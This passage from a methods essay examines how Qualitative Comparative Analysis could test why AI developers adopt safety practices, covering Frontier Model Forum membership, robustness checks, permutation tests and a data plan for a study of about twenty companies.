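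Researchers have often published with less. Cooper and Glaesser discuss Olav Schram Stokke's study of efforts to shame countries into following international fishing rules. The study had ten cases and five conditions, and only eight of the 32 rows were filled. *Flying high on low cost*, which compared 21 low-cost airlines on six conditions, is about as close in size to a study of AI developers as the published literature comes. At least 48 of its 64 rows were empty, since several airlines shared a configuration.

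These benchmarks are controversial. Mkrtchyan and Thiem, in *A Phantom Menace*, argue that Marx and Dusa's limits "do not prevent but force QCA to commit causal fallacies". For example, a researcher who dropped conviction to keep the table small might credit the law with what committed founders had done. Limiting the number of conditions protects against one kind of error but makes another more likely, so a researcher should choose conditions for theoretical reasons first and then ask whether there are enough cases to test them.

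Having enough cases may not help either. Thomann and Maggetti point out that the number of different configurations matters more than the number of cases. Nine of the 16 companies in the trial table share one row, and adding ten more like them would not fill the empty row. Some of the nine, such as Palantir and Scale AI, also train few large models of their own, so including them adds cases but little evidence about developers.

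### Developers that copy one another

A truth table treats each company's decisions as independent. But if three of the four developers that weakened their pause pledges were following the first, the table would count four cases where there was only one independent decision. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who objected that societies with the same custom might have borrowed it from each other.

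The six Forum members in the trial table are far from independent. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic. If we counted companies linked by investment as one case, the six would become three: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and Meta. Grouping them this way is probably too strict, since investors don't usually write a developer's safety policy, but three successes out of three are much more likely to happen by chance than six out of six.

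Shared standards have the same effect. Six of the eight companies in the White House study that make image or audio models sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets a standard for labelling where content came from. All 16 companies got credit for joining a safety forum because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium.

Copying is worth studying as a separate cause. A researcher could add a condition for whether a close competitor had already adopted the practice. If developers with such a competitor adopted it and otherwise similar developers did not, imitation would be a good explanation. This test requires a researcher to know the date of each decision. A single snapshot from 2026 would not be enough, because every developer had a competitor with a framework by then, so the condition could not explain any differences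 between them.

### Conditions that change within a year

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with four members: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The trial table counts all six as members because it uses membership at the end of 2024, but a researcher could reasonably use membership at the time the companies made their promises instead.

If we use that earlier date, Amazon and Meta move to the row for early signatories outside the Forum, next to Inflection. Two of the three companies in that row score at least 60%, so its consistency is 0.67, below the usual cut-off of 0.80. The solution then covers only four of the six high scorers, and its coverage falls from 1.00 to 0.67. This drop comes entirely from changing the date on which we measured Forum membership.

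Outcomes can change as quickly. The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in both its winter 2025 and summer 2026 indexes. The second time, four got a lower overall grade and one got a higher one. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so part of the change may come from the index rather than the companies. Even so, a study that used conditions from 2024 and outcomes from 2026 could easily pair a company's conduct with conditions that no longer applied.

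### Companies that disclose little

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator if they could not find enough public evidence. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose it therefore gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. The researchers accept that some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing details of a company's defences could help someone steal the weights.

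The institute's survey was meant to fill such gaps. It has 34 questions, 16 on whistleblowing and the rest on outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. Five of the nine companies in the index answered in 2026, the same number as in the previous edition, which covered eight companies (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

Missing evidence can bias QCA results as well as make them less precise. Suppose a researcher is testing the theory that developers are more careful when someone other than the chief executive can stop a release. A secretive company will score zero on that condition because outsiders don't know who can stop a release, and zero on careful conduct because they don't know what it tests. Several such companies will fall in the same row of the truth table with the same outcome, and the table will seem to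 confirm the theory even if it is false.

Leaving out the companies that did not answer would be worse, since only five would remain and all of them publish at least some safety work. It would be better to score each uncertain company twice, once with the lowest plausible value and once with the highest. If four companies each have one unknown condition, this gives 2^4, or 16, versions of the table. A route that appears in all 16 does not depend on guesses about the missing values.

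### Getting more out of the same companies

Researchers can get more cases by counting the same company several times. *QCA extensions* describes entering a case at several points in time, so that OpenAI in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 become separate cases. It also describes scoring the change in each condition between two dates. Twenty developers over three years would give 60 company-years, enough for five conditions even by the strict standard.

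Most of the extra cases gained by counting each company once per year would be repeats. A company whose circumstances and conduct stay the same for three years would count three times in the same row, making that row's consistency look better supported than it is. A company that published a framework in 2024 will usually still have one in 2025 without having made a second decision to adopt it. It would be better to drop each company after the year it first adopts the practice, and to report how many different companies each row contains.

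The main advantage of company-years over a single snapshot is that a researcher could see whether a new law, a rival's framework or a change of leadership came before a company acted.

Versions of safety frameworks could also serve as cases. Zhu found 43, more than the 32 rows in a truth table with five conditions. But every version belongs to a developer that adopted a framework, so comparing them can't explain why Mistral or DeepSeek did not. They would be better suited to studying a question such as when companies weaken their commitments, though companies that revise their frameworks often would dominate the results.

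Using fewer and broader conditions is more promising. Ragin (2024, *QCA Research Notes*) calls these "macro-conditions". For example, if a developer scores 0.2 for legal duties and 0.8 for public criticism, its score for being under *either* kind of pressure is the larger number, 0.8, and its score for *both* is the smaller, 0.2. Replacing two conditions with one halves the number of rows in the table. The drawback is that we can no longer tell which kind of pressure worked. Pressures that push in opposite directions, such as the EU's rules and the Pentagon's demands, should never go into the same condition.

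Thomann and Maggetti mention a two-step analysis as another way to shrink the table. A researcher could first use only law and competition to find the settings in which developers sometimes adopt a practice, then add conditions inside the company for those settings alone. This fits earlier studies of other industries, where outside pressure explained who took part and internal arrangements explained who followed through.

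Interviews can do the most to improve the cases we have, though they add no new ones. Schneider and Rohlfing (2014) recommend following a QCA with case studies of typical cases, to find out *how* the conditions produced the outcome, and of deviant cases, to find out what the analysis missed. In the trial table, Amazon and Meta would be the most useful typical cases. Both joined the Forum ten months after signing, so their staff could say whether membership changed anything or the practices were already in place. If nothing changed, Forum membership probably reflects a company's commitment rather than causing it.

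The obstacle is getting access to the developers. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen held 359 interviews for 17 companies, about 21 each, and studying 20 developers as thoroughly would take more than 400. Companies that ignore a survey are unlikely to let researchers interview their staff. Former staff may not be free to talk either. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Outside evaluators know a lot about the developers they have tested, but they have mostly tested the more open ones.

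Testing fewer conditions and doing a few well-chosen interviews would therefore help more than building a large dataset of company-years. Dates are still worth including because they are easy to collect and can rule out a condition that arose only after the practice was adopted.

### A data plan

A first study could start with 22 companies: the 20 that made the Seoul commitments, plus Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Twelve were on METR's December 2025 list and ten were not, so each outcome would have plenty of cases. The researcher should keep only companies that have trained and released their own general-purpose model since the start of 2025. That will remove a few, and if fewer than 16 remain, that would be a reason to use three conditions instead of four.

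The conditions should describe each company on January 1, 2026, the day California's law took effect, and the outcome should describe what the company did during 2026, so that causes come before effects. A study can score the outcome with both rules for safety frameworks from the discussion of adoption, the lenient one and the one that requires a test result to have changed a release. Publication of a framework alone would be a poor measure for 2026, since California now requires it of large developers.

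*Common Errors in QCA* (2024) advises researchers to name each condition with an adjective, such as "very rich" instead of "income", so that the name describes a set a case can belong to. "Competition" and "governance", like "income", name variables rather than sets, so the table turns the main explanations into four sets, with a fifth as a possible substitute. The thresholds are suggestions that a researcher would have to defend.

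| Condition | Source | Scoring rule | What only interviews can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly regulated | Estimates of training compute, company accounts, countries where the model is on sale | 1 if both California's duties for large developers and the EU's duties for systemic risk apply; 0.67 if one does; 0.33 if only the EU's lighter duties do; 0 if none do | Whether legal duties changed which tests the company ran |
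| Close to the frontier | Public leaderboards and release dates | Months behind the best available model: fully in at 3, crossover at 6, fully out at 12 | Whether managers shortened tests because of a particular rival |
| Widely used by the public | User figures from companies and app stores | Monthly users: fully in at 100 million, crossover at 10 million, fully out at 1 million | Whether lawsuits or bad publicity affected a release |
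| Internally restrained | Company charters, safety frameworks, evidence in the AI Safety Index | 1 if someone independent of the chief executive must approve a release; 0.67 if such a person or body can reverse one; 0.33 if safety staff only advise; 0 if the company has no such role | Whether anyone has used that power, and what happened to them |
| Linked to earlier adopters (substitute) | Membership list of the Frontier Model Forum | 1 for members, 0 for others | Whether staff copied another company's policy or wrote their own |

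Ragin's direct method converts the number of months a developer is behind the best model into a score for its membership in the set "close to the frontier". A developer four months behind is within the six-month crossover, so its *z* is 3 × (4 − 6) / (3 − 6), or 2, and its membership is 0.88. A developer nine months behind has a *z* of 3 × (9 − 6) / (6 − 12), or −1.5, and a membership of 0.18. The negation of this set is "not close to the frontier", which includes developers with good models that are a year old as well as developers with bad ones. *Common Errors in QCA* warns against treating the absence of a condition as its extreme opposite.

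Internal restraint is the condition that needs the most care, because it could overlap with the outcome. To keep the two separate, the researcher should score the condition by who has the authority to stop a release, and the outcome by whether test results have changed a release. OpenAI would score 0.67 on internal restraint, because its safety group only advises but its board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. If a company publishes nothing about its decisions, the researcher should run the analysis twice, scoring the company 0 the first time and 0.67 the second.

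Four conditions give a table of 16 rows, but the largest American developers probably share the first three: they are strictly regulated, close to the frontier and widely used. If nearly every developer meets either all three conditions or none, most rows will be empty however many companies are included. The researcher should therefore score each company on the conditions before scoring the outcome. If two conditions classify almost every company the same way, they should be merged, and the fifth condition could replace the one removed.

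The interviews should come after the first analysis, when the table shows where they are needed. For each row with a clear outcome, one company would be enough to trace how the decision was made. Where two companies share a row but behave differently, the researcher should visit both. For each company, the researcher should interview someone who helped decide on a recent release, someone who ran the safety tests, and an outsider who has seen the work, such as an evaluator. The researcher could ask them when the company first discussed the practice, which rivals' policies it considered, and whether a test had ever delayed a launch. Because a cancelled release leaves no public trace, only a developer's staff may know about its most careful decision in 2026.

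## Whether the results of the method can be trusted

A study of developers could follow that plan carefully and still get the wrong answer. The researcher might score one company wrongly, or credit a condition with an effect that something else caused. Critics of QCA have measured how much such mistakes affect the results, either by altering published data and repeating the analysis or by analyzing invented data for which they knew the correct answer.

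### Wrong scores

Hug's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2013) altered data on 16 rich countries that earlier QCA studies had used. The outcome was a generous welfare state, and the four conditions were a strong left-wing party, strong unions, a corporatist economy (one where unions and employers help to set policy) and a socially homogeneous population. In the original data, countries with strong unions and a corporatist economy had a generous welfare state if they also had either a strong left-wing party or a homogeneous population.

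Hug removed each of the 16 countries in turn, then every possible pair. Hug then restored all 16 and reversed the outcome of each country in turn, then of every pair. Removing one country changed the result in 2 of 16 runs, and reversing one outcome changed it in 4 of 16. Hug writes that the original result survived in just under 40% of the runs with two reversed outcomes, but the detailed results show it in only 21 of 120, or 17.5%.

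The effect of reversed outcomes on the result depends on how the researcher treats a row whose cases disagree. Austria and the four Nordic countries share a row. If one of their outcomes is reversed, four of the five still have a generous welfare state. A researcher who accepts only rows whose cases all agree would drop this row, while one who uses a consistency cut-off of 0.75 would keep it. The table, recalculated from Hug's data, shows how often the original result survives under each rule.

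| Change to the data | Only perfect rows count | Rows at 0.75 or above count |
|---|---|---|
| One country removed | 14 of 16 (88%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Two countries removed | 91 of 120 (76%) | 91 of 120 (76%) |
| One outcome reversed | 7 of 16 (44%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Two outcomes reversed | 21 of 120 (18%) | 56 of 120 (47%) |

If a row contains only one country, a lenient cut-off can't stop a reversed outcome from changing how the row is classified. Ireland, Belgium, Japan and New Zealand were each the only country in their row, and reversing any one of their outcomes changed the result under both rules. Inflection AI is in the same position in the trial truth table on the White House commitments.

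Errors at this rate are realistic. Hug cites a survey in which about 10% of people misreported whether they had changed jobs, and estimates that up to 20% of the outcomes in some data on civil war and protest are wrong. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on 24% of the scores. But some of the mistakes should cancel out in each company's total, which combines 30 indicators.

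One wrong score could also have changed the results for the 17 multinationals. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen gave the bank CAPITAL 0.5 for carrying out its social responsibility policy. If they had given it 0, the consistency of its route (easy concealment, an opportunity and managers who disagree) would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.81, which most researchers would still accept. But the consistency of the truth-table row that CAPITAL shares with the food company EDIBLE would have fallen to 0.73, below the study's cut-off of 0.748. The software would then have dropped the row, and the solution would no longer have covered EDIBLE, the only company fully on the route. A smaller mistake, such as a score of 0.25, would not have removed the row.

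### The double bind

Adding cases would make each one matter less, but it would give researchers more chances to make mistakes. Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, simulated hundreds of thousands of data sets in which a known rule linked four yes-or-no conditions to an outcome. Each data set had between 20 and 300 cases, up to three of which broke the rule. In some data sets every configuration that the rule allowed was equally common, while in others a few were much more common than the rest, as they usually are in real data.

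Arel-Bundock ran QCA on each data set and split the solution into the separate causal claims it implied. If the software returned several solutions that fitted equally well, only the most accurate one counted, which gives the method an advantage. The table gives the average share of claims that were false.

| Cases | Cases that broke the rule | Consistency cut-off | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
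| 300 | 1 | 1.00 | About 38% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.00 | Over 70% |
| About 50 | 1 | 0.75 | About 20% |
| About 20 | 1 | 0.75 | About 30% |
| About 20 | 3 | 0.75 | About 60% |

With a cut-off of 1.00, one bad case disqualifies its whole row, so adding good cases didn't help. A cut-off of 0.75 improved the results considerably, but only in large data sets.

Even when the data contained no errors, QCA rarely found the whole rule with fewer than about 70 cases, and it typically needed more than 300 when some configurations were much more common than others. Half of the 199 QCA articles that Arel-Bundock collected from 2016 to 2019 had fewer than 63 cases. A study of 20 developers would be at the bottom of the simulated range. It would probably find only part of the rule, and one wrong score could make nearly a third of its claims false.

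In a reply to earlier critics, Rohlfing and Schneider (2014) argued that most of the faults lie in how researchers use QCA and not in the method. They point out that early critics of regression also found serious problems, and that statisticians responded by working out when regression fails instead of abandoning it. Some supporters of QCA go further and reject simulations altogether, because nobody can look up the history of an artificial case. A researcher who knows a company well is less likely to score it wrongly, and Arel-Bundock agrees that this knowledge protects against errors. This argument works well for the 17 multinationals, which the researchers knew from hundreds of interviews, but much less well for AI developers that don't answer a questionnaire.

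### Small changes in the settings

A researcher can score every case correctly and still get a result that depends on where the cut-offs are. *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* (Krogslund, Choi and Poertner, 2015) uses the set of rich countries to show how arbitrary a crossover point can be. In 2005, ten countries, including Hungary, Oman and Barbados, had an income per person within 10% of the world average. An expert would struggle to say which of them marks the point where a country becomes more rich than poor.

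Krogslund and colleagues re-ran three published studies with thousands of combinations of settings. Small changes to the settings often produced different routes to the outcome, some of which contradicted each other. They also added a condition with random scores to each study, and in all three it was more likely than not to become part of a "sufficient" combination.

That last result is alarming, but it doesn't give the error rate of a careful study, because Krogslund and colleagues drew their consistency cut-offs from the whole range between 0 and 1, including values far below the 0.75 or 0.80 that QCA textbooks recommend. An earlier test by another researcher, which tried only a few settings, had found the results fairly stable. Rohlfing and Schneider accept that researchers should routinely test different settings, and say the test is whether a result survives other *equally plausible*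 choices. In a study of AI developers, a result would fail that test if it appeared when "close to the frontier" meant less than five months behind the best model but disappeared when it meant less than six.

### Patterns that arise by chance

In *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Braumoeller (2015) proposed a permutation test to measure how easily chance could produce a result. The researcher randomly shuffles the outcomes among the companies, so that any link between the conditions and the outcome is accidental, and then recalculates the consistency of a route. The researcher repeats this many times. The share of shuffles that fit at least as well as the real data is the *p*-value, the probability of a fit at least that good if the conditions had nothing to do with the outcome.

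The software in *A Simple Permutation Test for Type I Error in fsQCA* shuffles the outcomes 10,000 times by default. It then raises the *p*-values to account for the number of rows in the truth table, because a table with 16 rows has 16 chances of producing a good fit by luck. The simplest correction multiplies the *p*-value by the number of rows.

The 17 multinationals are few enough to work out the answer exactly. Seven scored 1 for carrying out their policies, five scored 0.5 and five scored 0. CAPITAL's route has a consistency of 1.00 whenever EDIBLE is dealt a 1 and the route's four partial members are each dealt at least 0.5:

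*p* = 7/17 × (11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) = 0.075

A perfect score would therefore occur by chance about one time in 13. Multiplying this *p*-value by the 16 rows gives a number above 1, so this route alone is no evidence against chance. The same is true of each of the other two routes to implementation.

The chance of all three routes fitting perfectly is far lower, about 1 in 6,500. But that figure exaggerates the evidence, because the software chose the routes after finding which rows fitted. A better test would repeat the whole analysis on every shuffled data set and count how often *any* set of routes fitted as well. Braumoeller applied the permutation test to a study of why protest movements succeeded in the Arab Spring, and found that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to luck.

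The objection that the result could be due to chance is weaker for the trial truth table, in which the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. There are 8,008 ways to choose six companies from 16, so if the ranks were random, those six would come top once in 8,008 times. A researcher would have to try about 400 unrelated conditions to have a 5% chance of finding one that fitted as well.

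A fit this good is more likely to arise by chance if companies linked by large investments count as one. The six members then become three groups out of 13, and the probability rises to 1 in 286. A researcher who tried 20 unrelated conditions would have about a 7% chance of finding such a fit. The number of cases is also borderline. Hug cites two standards for a necessary condition, one requiring at least six supporting cases and the other at least seven.

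Stricter tests also make researchers more likely to reject a row that really does lead to the outcome. A test's power is its ability to detect a real pattern. Rohlfing (2018), in *Power and False Negatives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, estimated the power of 63 published truth-table analyses and found that about half had low power even under the most favourable assumptions. If a study of only 20 developers found no route to adoption, that would be weak evidence that none exists.

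### Hidden causes and reversed ones

A permutation test can't detect a third factor that produces both the condition and the outcome. Baumgartner gives an invented example in *Parsimony and Causality*. Suppose that a high level of education has only two possible causes, a large native-born population and a high national income, and that strong left-wing parties also have only two, a large native-born population and strong unions. Every country with strong left-wing parties and weak unions will then have a high level of education, because its parties must result from a large native-born population, which also leads to a high level of education. This pattern has no exceptions, even though the parties have no effect on education.

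As with those left-wing parties, a hidden cause could explain the link between Forum membership and safety practices. Wealth is a poor candidate, since Apple and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world and scored only 13% and 50%. Building the most advanced models is a better candidate. It gives a company a reason to join an association for developers of such models, and it also exposes the company to the dangers that red-teaming is meant to find.

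The order of events could be the reverse of what the table suggests. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and Anthropic's early red-teaming came before the Forum existed, so membership can't have caused them. Rohlfing and Schneider concede that common causes and reverse causation threaten QCA as they do other methods, and that QCA users had hardly discussed these problems.

Researchers can put some information about timing into the truth table by using the order of two events as a condition, a suggestion that *QCA extensions* repeats from Ragin's original book. For example, a study of developers could record whether a close rival published a safety framework before the developer came under California's law. It couldn't use the date of the developer's own framework this way, because companies that never published one have no date.

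Another weakness of the Forum result is that Wang and colleagues noticed the pattern in scores they had already completed. Such a pattern needs testing on data not used to find it. The AI Safety Index offers a partial test, because five of its nine companies were not in the White House study. In the summer 2026 edition, the four companies that had belonged to the Forum at the end of 2024 took the top four places, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. In the winter 2025 edition, however, xAI was fourth and Meta, one of the four members, was sixth. Membership therefore looks like a fair predictor of safety work, but not a reliable enough one to match its perfect result in the trial table.

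### Which solution describes causes

QCA users also disagree about which of the three solutions to believe. Baumgartner argues for the parsimonious one on the grounds that a cause must make a difference. If every rich country with strong left-wing parties and few foreign residents has a high level of education, so does every such country with a blond prime minister. The longer description is still true, but the hair colour makes no difference. On this view, a solution describes causes only if nothing in it can be removed without making it false.

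Baumgartner tested the solutions on the invented countries, using complete data with no errors. The complex solution included unions and left-wing parties, which had no effect on education. The parsimonious solution, a large native-born population or a high income, was correct. Baumgartner and Thiem (2020), in *Often Trusted but Never (Properly) Tested*, ran a larger series of these tests and reached the same conclusion. They told researchers looking for causes to stop using the complex and intermediate solutions immediately, especially in medicine and public health.

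To reach the parsimonious solution, the software had to assume that six configurations with no cases would have led to a high level of education. Five of the six could not exist under the rule that generated the data. One of these combined a large native-born population with weak left-wing parties, although in this invented world a large native-born population always produces strong left-wing parties.

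Schneider and other defenders of the intermediate solution find such assumptions unacceptable. They also think the case for the parsimonious solution depends on conditions that real data seldom meet. Schneider analysed 21 data sets in four ways each. Only 17 of the 84 results met the critics' own standard for a causal reading, which is that the solution fits well enough and has no rival. Schneider thinks a truth table can establish a pattern across cases, but researchers have to find the mechanism inside the cases before they call the pattern causal.

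Baumgartner and Thiem have the better argument about what a solution should leave out. Their rule would remove managers' disagreement, a puzzling condition, from the route that EDIBLE followed. But choosing the parsimonious solution doesn't solve wrong scores, since the high error rates that Arel-Bundock reports are all for parsimonious solutions.

A rival method, coincidence analysis (CNA), removes unnecessary conditions without inventing cases. QCA has to fill empty rows because it simplifies by comparing pairs of rows. In its current form, CNA first checks whether each condition is sufficient by itself, and adds others only where necessary. In the made-up example data, every country with a high income also has a high level of education, so CNA can immediately accept high income as sufficient. Rohlfing and Schneider don't object to this, because they don't think QCA has to use any particular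 algorithm.

### The limits of present and absent

Clarke (2020), in *Logical Constraints*, argues that QCA's logic, a two-valued algebra, restricts what researchers can say about sets and their interactions and is too weak to express modern theories in social science. It also limits causes to necessary and sufficient conditions and leaves no room for counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in different circumstances.

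In the racing model, safety falls as rivals are added, and each team's choice depends on the others'. A truth table with a condition called "many rivals" could not record how far safety falls or how the teams' choices depend on each other. Fuzzy scores help less than they seem to, because the truth table converts them back to present or absent.

Rohlfing and Schneider answer that the method should match the theory. Some theories are about amounts and others are about sets. "No developer publishes a safety framework without either a legal duty or committed founders" is a claim about sets, and one clear exception would count against it. Ide and Mello (2022), in *QCA in International Relations*, likewise list the distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions among the method's advantages. Clarke's objection is therefore a good reason not to test the racing model with QCA, but not a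 reason to avoid QCA for every question about developers.

### What other methods could show about developers

Seawright (2005), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis vis-à-vis Regression*, proposes judging a method by how many hard-to-test assumptions readers must accept to believe its findings. All the alternatives to QCA require some such assumptions.

In a simple regression on the 16 companies, Forum membership is associated with a score 37 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 62 points. Early signing is associated with a score 4 points lower, but the interval runs from 28 points lower to 19 higher, so the direction is unknown. These intervals are useful, and QCA has no equivalent. But they depend on the assumptions that the companies acted independently and that membership would make the same difference to a company whenever it signed. Both estimates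 also rely on comparisons with Inflection, so the regression depends on that one company as heavily as QCA does.

Regression would be more useful with many more observations, such as the 710 commitments that Zhu traced through revisions of safety frameworks. A researcher could estimate whether companies weaken demanding commitments more often than easy ones, after allowing for differences between companies.

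CNA would reduce the trial table to Forum membership alone. It can also look for causal chains, so it would suit a theory that outside pressure changes a company's internal rules, which then change its releases. But it can't establish which way causation runs when a condition and the outcome match perfectly. The Forum members and the high scorers are the same six companies, so the data fit equally well whether membership makes companies careful or careful companies choose to join.

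Process tracing could tell these apart at a particular company. It means following the evidence inside one case, such as dated documents and interviews, to find out whether and how a suspected cause produced the outcome. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that joining the Forum did or did not lead Meta to adopt a certain test, and looks for an internal memo that gives the Forum's guidance as the reason. The researcher guesses that such a memo would turn up 40% of the time if membership mattered and 5% of the time if it didn't. Finding it would raise the probability that membership mattered:

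(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89

Failing to find it would lower the probability only to 0.39, because companies don't write everything down. A draft of the test dated before Meta had any contact with the Forum would lower it much more. These numbers are invented, but the method works the same way with rougher judgements. Rohlfing and Schneider see no conflict between QCA and this kind of updating.

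Findings from process tracing at Meta might not hold for Amazon, so the method works best alongside a comparison of many companies. Schneider and Rohlfing warn researchers not to borrow the rules for combining case studies with regression, because QCA is used to make different claims. For example, if the claim is that Forum membership is sufficient for careful conduct, a careless member is evidence against it and is worth studying closely, but a careful company outside the Forum is consistent with it, since other conditions may also lead to careful conduct.

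### Checks for a study of developers

Rohlfing and Schneider wrote in 2014 that robustness tests were still the exception in published QCA studies. The table shows six such tests of the trial result that Forum membership leads to a score of at least 60%. Unless otherwise noted, a row counts if its consistency is at least 0.80.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove each company in turn | The result survives 15 of 16 removals. Without Inflection, early signing fits equally well |
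| Reverse each company's outcome in turn | It survives 15 of 16 reversals, but only 9 of 16 if rows must be perfect |
| Move the line for a high score | At 50%, coverage falls to 0.67. At 70%, consistency falls to 0.67 and the result fails |
| Use membership in July 2023 | Consistency stays at 1.00, but coverage falls to 0.67 |
| Shuffle the outcomes | A match this good has a probability of 1 in 8,008, or 1 in 286 with linked companies grouped |
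| Try other data | Members took the top four places in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, but not in the winter 2025 edition |

A full study should also add a random condition, as Krogslund and colleagues did, and report how often the software includes it at reasonable settings. They recommend showing the results for all possible settings before using knowledge of the cases to defend one choice. Researchers could make that choice more credible by publishing their conditions and cut-offs before scoring any outcomes. They should also release the scores so that others can reverse the doubtful ones.

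Finally, a study should report every solution that fits the data equally well, because choosing only one would be a guess. QCA returned a single solution for 77% of Arel-Bundock's simulated data sets and two for another 13%, but it returned 72 for one data set.
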